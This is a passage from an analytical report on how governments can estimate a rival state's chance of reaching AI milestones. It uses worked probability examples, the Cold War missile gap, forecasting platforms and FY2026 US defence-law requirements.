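| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The US and UK scales differ slightly. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale, so allies who exchange reports should include the numbers.

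The UK government prefers to express probabilities in words because most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. But words also hide differences between estimates. The median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 from the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts differed by a factor of eight, yet a British analyst would have to call both a "remote chance". When an assessment draws on a panel that answered in numbers, it makes sense to print the number beside the word.

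British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then briefly explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. American analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. This rule is sensible because a busy reader could easily remember "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" as a high chance of something.

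These rules followed a serious intelligence failure, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. According to a research note from the National Intelligence University, that estimate was among those that used confidence language without explanation. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of whether analysts properly express their uncertainty, and the first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required them to explain the basis for their confidence.

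A panel median can be very precise and still deserve low confidence. Suppose 1,500 researchers give a milestone a median probability of 20%, with a sampling error of one or two points. The small error shows only that another sample of similar researchers would probably give about the same median. On the British criteria for confidence, the information is limited because few respondents have seen a rival's unreleased models, and the analysis is weak if respondents read the question in different ways or if sceptics didn't reply. The subject also changes quickly, which lowers confidence further.

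Whether confidence in an estimate is low or high can affect when a government should act. Suppose an analyst gives a rival a 25% chance of reaching a milestone and expects a new intelligence report next month. She thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the report will raise her estimate to 55%, and that otherwise it will lower it to 10%. This is consistent with her present estimate, because 1/3 × 55% + 2/3 × 10% = 25%. A minister could reasonably wait a month for the report before making an expensive decision. If no report were likely to move the estimate by more than a percentage point or two, the minister would have little reason to wait.

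### From a worldwide forecast to a rival's

In an invented example, a panel gives a 20% chance that at least one developer in the world reaches a milestone by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance by the end of 2029. Analysts believe that the rival will reach it one or two years after the first developer, with both lags equally likely. They want to know the rival's chance of reaching it by the end of 2030.

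With a one-year lag, the first developer has to succeed by the end of 2029. With a two-year lag, it has to succeed by the end of 2028. The rival's chance is therefore

½ × 30% + ½ × 20% = 25%.

Now suppose the panel had answered a stricter question, which also required the system to do physical work, and had given 4% and 6% instead. The same calculation gives

½ × 6% + ½ × 4% = 5%.

The rival's estimated chance is five times lower, even though the analysts' view of it hasn't changed. A gap this large is quite possible in practice, given how much question wording affects answers to ESPAI.

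The calculation assumes that the lag is stable. If export controls or a ban on copying from foreign models left a one-in-four chance that the rival couldn't follow by 2030, the 25% probability would fall to about 19%. Most current estimates put released Chinese models less than a year behind, which is a shorter lag than those in the example. Analysts who used those estimates would need the panel's forecast for a date in 2030.

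It also assumes that the lag doesn't depend on when the milestone arrives. In the example, the rival always reaches the milestone in time if the first developer reaches it by the end of 2028, which contributes 20 of the 25 percentage points. The other five come from the 10% chance that the first developer reaches it during 2029, since the rival then has a 50% chance of following in time. If a 2029 arrival would probably come from an easily copied method, raising the chance of a one-year lag to 80%, the total would be 28%. If it would come from a secret breakthrough, making a two-year lag certain, the total would be 20%.

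Finally, the calculation leaves out the chance that the rival is first, even though the panel's question covers developers everywhere. Suppose the panel gives a 40% probability that any developer reaches the milestone by the end of 2030, and the rival has a one-in-ten chance of being first, whatever the date. The rival's probability of reaching it by then rises from 25% to 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 25%, or 26.5%.

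| Version of the example | Rival's chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| One or two years' lag, equally likely | 25% |
| Lag certainly one year | 30% |
| Lag certainly two years | 20% |
| One chance in four that the rival can't follow by 2030 | 19% |
| One chance in ten that the rival is first | 26.5% |
| Stricter wording | 5% |

The definition of the milestone matters much more here than the lag, although analysts would probably spend most of their time arguing about the lag. They should settle the definition before they look for a panel to cite.

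### Sound uses of a panel

Analysts can use a panel's forecast as a base rate, the starting estimate that they adjust for their own evidence. Suppose the panel gives a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that a rival is on course to reach a milestone. If analysts have a secret report that is three times as likely to exist if the rival is on course as if it isn't, the odds become 1 to 1 and the estimate rises to 50%. They should adjust only for evidence that the panel lacked. If newspapers had published the report's contents before the panel answered, the analysts would be counting the same evidence twice.

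Conditional forecasts can help a government compare policies. The panel might give the rival a 35% chance of reaching a milestone if chip exports become easier and a 15% chance if they become harder. The 20-point difference isn't necessarily the effect of the policy, because exporting countries might tighten controls in response to a sudden advance by the rival. Tighter controls would then be a sign of faster progress. It would be better to ask the panel about a specific rule adopted on a specific date, assuming the same events up to that date.

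Panels can also help choose early indicators. Under Directive 203, analysts should, where appropriate, identify indicators that would change their judgments. For a useful indicator, the chance of seeing it must be quite different depending on whether the rival will succeed. Panelists could estimate these chances, and Bayes' rule then shows how far each observation should move an estimate of 25%:

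| Indicator | Chance of seeing it if the rival will succeed | Chance if it won't | Estimate if seen | Estimate if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very large new data centre | 80% | 60% | 31% | 14% |
| Top researchers stop publishing and move to one site | 40% | 5% | 73% | 17% |

The data centre is a weak sign of success, because the rival would probably build one anyway. Not finding one after a thorough search is more informative. These estimates apply to each indicator by itself. The two may well occur together, so analysts can't simply apply one adjustment after the other.

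Comparison with a panel can also reveal a disagreement that needs explaining. Suppose government analysts put the chance that the rival reaches the milestone by the end of 2030 at 60%, while the panel puts the chance that at least one developer does so at 40%. Because the rival is one of those developers, no assumption about its lag can reconcile the two figures. The analysts must either be using an easier definition of the milestone or expect it sooner than the panel does, perhaps because they know about a secret program. Under Directive 203, analysts should tell their readers about significant differences between intelligence agencies, and they could sensibly do the same when they differ greatly from an outside panel.

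### Foretell and Cosmic Bazaar

Questions about a rival's general direction are often too vague to score. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) describe how to break them into measurable parts. They worked on Foretell, a forecasting project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a forerunner of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Foretell's roughly 1,000 registered forecasters were mainly graduate students in relevant fields.

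The method has five steps:

1. Analysts write scenarios for three to seven years ahead. CSET's three scenarios for 2025 combined rising or falling US–China tensions with a growing or shrinking AI industry. (It left out falling tensions with a shrinking industry as unlikely.)
2. They break each scenario into predictors, the trends that would come before it, and find metrics for each predictor. For rising tensions, the metrics included trade and visas.
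3. They collect past values of each metric and ask forecasters for future ones.
4. They extend the past values with a statistical model and subtract the result from the forecasters' answer. The difference is called the trend departure.
5. They divide each departure by the model's 95% confidence interval, so that steady and erratic metrics are comparable, and average the results for each predictor.

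For example, forecasters expected US–China trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the trend. Dividing that gap by the confidence interval of $156 billion gives a departure of 0.9. The other three metrics for rising tensions were fewer visas for Chinese citizens with exceptional skills (1.1), less favourable public opinion of China (0.5) and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace (0). The four scores averaged 0.6. An analyst who gave trade half the weight and the incursions a tenth would get 0.8.

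Page and colleagues didn't calculate a score for each whole scenario because they thought that, with so few metrics, another round of averaging would magnify the errors in choosing and weighting them. They concluded only that the two scenarios with rising tensions looked most likely. The 0.6 shows that forecasters expected a metric to leave its trend. This is a useful warning to reconsider a policy, but the 0.6 isn't a probability and doesn't measure how likely any scenario is.

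The method was also intended to help officials who disagree find out which measurable facts they disagree about. However, forecasters who want a particular policy might answer dishonestly to promote it. This danger seems more serious for forecasts about a rival than for most subjects, because people in the AI and defence industries can gain a lot when a government is alarmed.

The *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senators Husted and Warner, lists many possible metrics for China. These include the number of AI chips that Chinese companies make each year, the share of usable chips from each factory, the computing capacity of the five best-equipped organisations, the computation used to train important models, and how widely the army, hospitals and banks use those models. The bill would also have officials compare how well Chinese and US models can speed up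 AI research. Applying Foretell's method to chip production would show whether forecasters expected a break from the trend, before the factories' output confirmed it.

The UK government has run a forecasting platform for its staff, Cosmic Bazaar, since April 2020. The Economist reported a year later that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts there, using only public information. Such a platform gives officials practice in estimating probabilities and shows them their scores. It could also help explain why a government's analysts disagree with an outside panel. If officials using public information agree with the panel while analysts with secret evidence don't, the secret evidence is a likely reason. If the officials also disagree with the panel, the reason may be an assumption shared across the government.

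### Unsound uses

The simplest mistake is to treat a forecast for the whole world as a forecast for the rival. In the worked example, an official who did this would report a 40% chance by the end of 2030 instead of 25%. Headlines such as "experts expect AGI by 2040" don't name a country, so readers who are worried about a rival tend to assume the forecast is about that rival.

Outside experts are also unlikely to detect secret programs. Suppose an analyst thinks there's a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden AI project, and that outsiders would have a 10% chance of noticing it. If a panel of experts has seen no sign of one, her estimate should fall only to about 18%. Asking a thousand experts instead of 20 hardly helps if they all read the same public sources. Experts can still help with other questions, such as how much computing power a hidden project would need and what traces it would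 leave.

Agreement among several panels can be just as misleading. Suppose three panels each give the rival a 25% chance, and an official had a prior of 10%. If the panels had independent evidence, the formula from the section on combining probabilities would give odds of (1/3)³ / (1/9)², or 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance. If all three had relied on the same benchmark charts and news reports, the combined estimate would still be 25%. AI panels share many of their sources, and their past errors seem to have been correlated, so the second case is much closer to the truth. In the worst case, a panel bases its forecast on a government estimate, and the government then cites the panel as confirmation.

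Inferring intent from capability is harder to avoid, because evidence of capability is much easier to collect than evidence of intent. A rival with enough chips to train a very powerful model might use them to serve customers instead. Analysts should estimate separately whether the rival could reach a milestone and whether it's trying to. The belief that a rival will build something because it can is an assumption. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* ask analysts to distinguish judgments based on information from those based only on assumptions, and to understand what follows if an assumption is wrong.

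### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, or soon would be, in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviets had tested one in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. US intelligence estimates then changed as follows:

| Date | US intelligence estimate |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototype ICBMs ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
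| August 1958 | Able to have 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

The true number in 1961 was even lower. The Soviets had only four operational launch pads, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, apart from those on their test range in Kazakhstan. The United States had several dozen ICBMs by the end of that year.

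The largest figures were for what Soviet industry could produce, but people often took them as forecasts of what it would produce. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the newest estimate covered what the Soviets would probably do rather than what they could do. Critics accused the Eisenhower administration of changing the method to get a lower number. The change was correct in principle, but the new estimate was still at least 35 times too high.

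Many of those involved also had an interest in how large the gap appeared. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, usually gave higher figures than the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. Democratic politicians, including Senators Stuart Symington and John F. Kennedy, accused Eisenhower of neglecting the country's defence. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about his missiles because it suited him for Americans to believe him. There was so little evidence that people could sincerely choose the estimate that fitted their interests, without lying.

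The main cause was missing evidence. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights ended after the Soviets shot down a plane in May 1960. The photographs showed no ICBMs deployed outside the test range. Sceptics could take this as a sign that the Soviets had few, while others could reply that the planes hadn't flown over the right places.

The absence of sightings was still some evidence that there were few missile sites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each site had an independent 10% chance of appearing in the photographs. The chance of missing all of 25 sites would be 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, while the chance of missing both of two sites would be 81%. Finding nothing would then be about 11 times as likely with two sites as with 25. But if the Soviets had put every site in a region that the planes never reached, finding nothing would be no evidence of how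 many there were. Analysts who search for hidden AI data centres face the same problem, so when they report finding none, they should state how much of the country they searched.

Satellite photographs settled the question of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had. The first successful US spy satellite returned film in August 1960, and after more photography the September 1961 US intelligence estimate cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. AI has no obvious equivalent, because a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show how capable the model inside it is.

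### Whether to publish

A published forecast can change the likelihood of the event it predicts. Suppose two governments would each speed up their AI programs if they thought the other had more than a 20% chance of reaching a milestone by 2030. Each puts the other's chance at 15%. A respected panel then publishes an estimate of 25% for each, and both governments speed up, which raises the true chance to 35%. The panel will later seem right, or even too cautious, and scoring its forecast against the outcome wouldn't reveal that the forecast caused the acceleration.

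It's hard to tell how often an alarming estimate leads a government to speed up. A government that speeds up usually has several reasons, and may cite a forecast to justify something it already wanted. The missile gap is some evidence that alarming estimates add to the pressure for a build-up. The Kennedy administration built 1,000 Minuteman missiles even after it knew that the gap had favoured the United States, though domestic politics may explain this better than forecasts do.

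That case is also an argument for publishing forecasts of a rival's AI progress. The official estimates were secret, but figures leaked, and politicians and journalists quoted the ones they liked. Eisenhower had photographs that suggested a smaller threat but was unwilling to reveal the U-2 flights, so the public heard the alarming numbers without the best evidence against them. Keeping AI forecasts secret could easily have the same result.

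Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Readers of the LEAP report noticed its error about the 2030 scenarios within weeks. A government panel's secret report would have had far fewer readers to catch such an error. Publication lets others score the forecasts too, and makes the bad ones harder to forget.

Even reassuring information can have unwelcome effects. In October 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric announced that US nuclear forces were clearly stronger than the Soviet Union's. His announcement helped end the American political debate over a missile gap, but some historians think it also encouraged Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year to make up the difference.

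On balance, publishing outside panels' forecasts seems better than withholding them, provided that the question, the range of answers and the conditions appear with them. Including forecasts that assume restraint, such as the rival's chance if both countries slow down, would help readers see that a race isn't the only possibility. Publishing a government's own estimate needs more care. If the government published 60% next to a public panel's 25%, a rival could guess that it had secret evidence and start looking for the source.

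### What US law requires

The defence authorization law for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, explicitly requires an assessment of adversaries' advanced AI. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The provision ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up, by 1 April 2026, a committee of senior officials led by the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

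The committee must assess how adversaries' technology, operations and military doctrine for AI might develop over various periods, "including any pursuit or development by such adversaries of artificial general intelligence". It must also analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences against it. Separately, it must analyse the forecast development of AI technologies that could lead to AGI, whoever builds them. The Deputy Secretary's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be public. The section expires at the end of 2027.

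*Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that the final text doesn't define AGI. An earlier version defined it as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The committee will therefore have to choose a definition, and it should publish it next to any probability or date. It should also keep its forecast of AGI separate from its assessment of adversaries.

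The law's intelligence provisions are less specific about AI. Section 6623 of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires a strategy for coordinating and sharing foreign intelligence on critical and emerging technologies. Section 6708 requires a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' most authoritative kind of joint assessment, of China's advances in biotechnology. The Director of National Intelligence can include other sciences or technologies he or she considers related, but the table of contents for the intelligence division lists no separate estimate of China's AI. The Husted–Warner bill would require annual reports on China's AI, the first within 180 days of enactment.

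Section 6306 also tightens the training requirement for the standards in Directive 203, which must now be taught in a separate course. Analysts who write about a rival's AI will therefore have learned to separate likelihood from confidence, though the course won't cover how to judge an AI survey.

### A model paragraph

An assessment based on the worked example could read as follows. The panel, its range of answers and the indicators are invented.

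> The rival is unlikely (about 25%) to have an AI system that meets the definition in Annex A by the end of 2030. This estimate starts from a March survey of 60 outside specialists, 41 of whom replied. Their median forecasts were a 20% chance that any developer will meet the definition by the end of 2028 and a 30% chance by the end of 2029. For 2029, the middle half of their answers ran from 10% to 55%. We assume that the rival will follow the first developer after one or two years, with equal probability. Other plausible assumptions about the lag give 19% to 30%. A stricter definition, which includes physical work, gives about 5%. We have low confidence in this assessment because the specialists have not seen the rival's unreleased models, and our estimate of the lag comes from released ones. We would raise the estimate if the rival's next two models each matched the world's best within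 six months on tests that their developers had not seen, or if its leading researchers stopped publishing and moved to one site. We would lower it if the rival's supply of advanced chips fell by half for a year.
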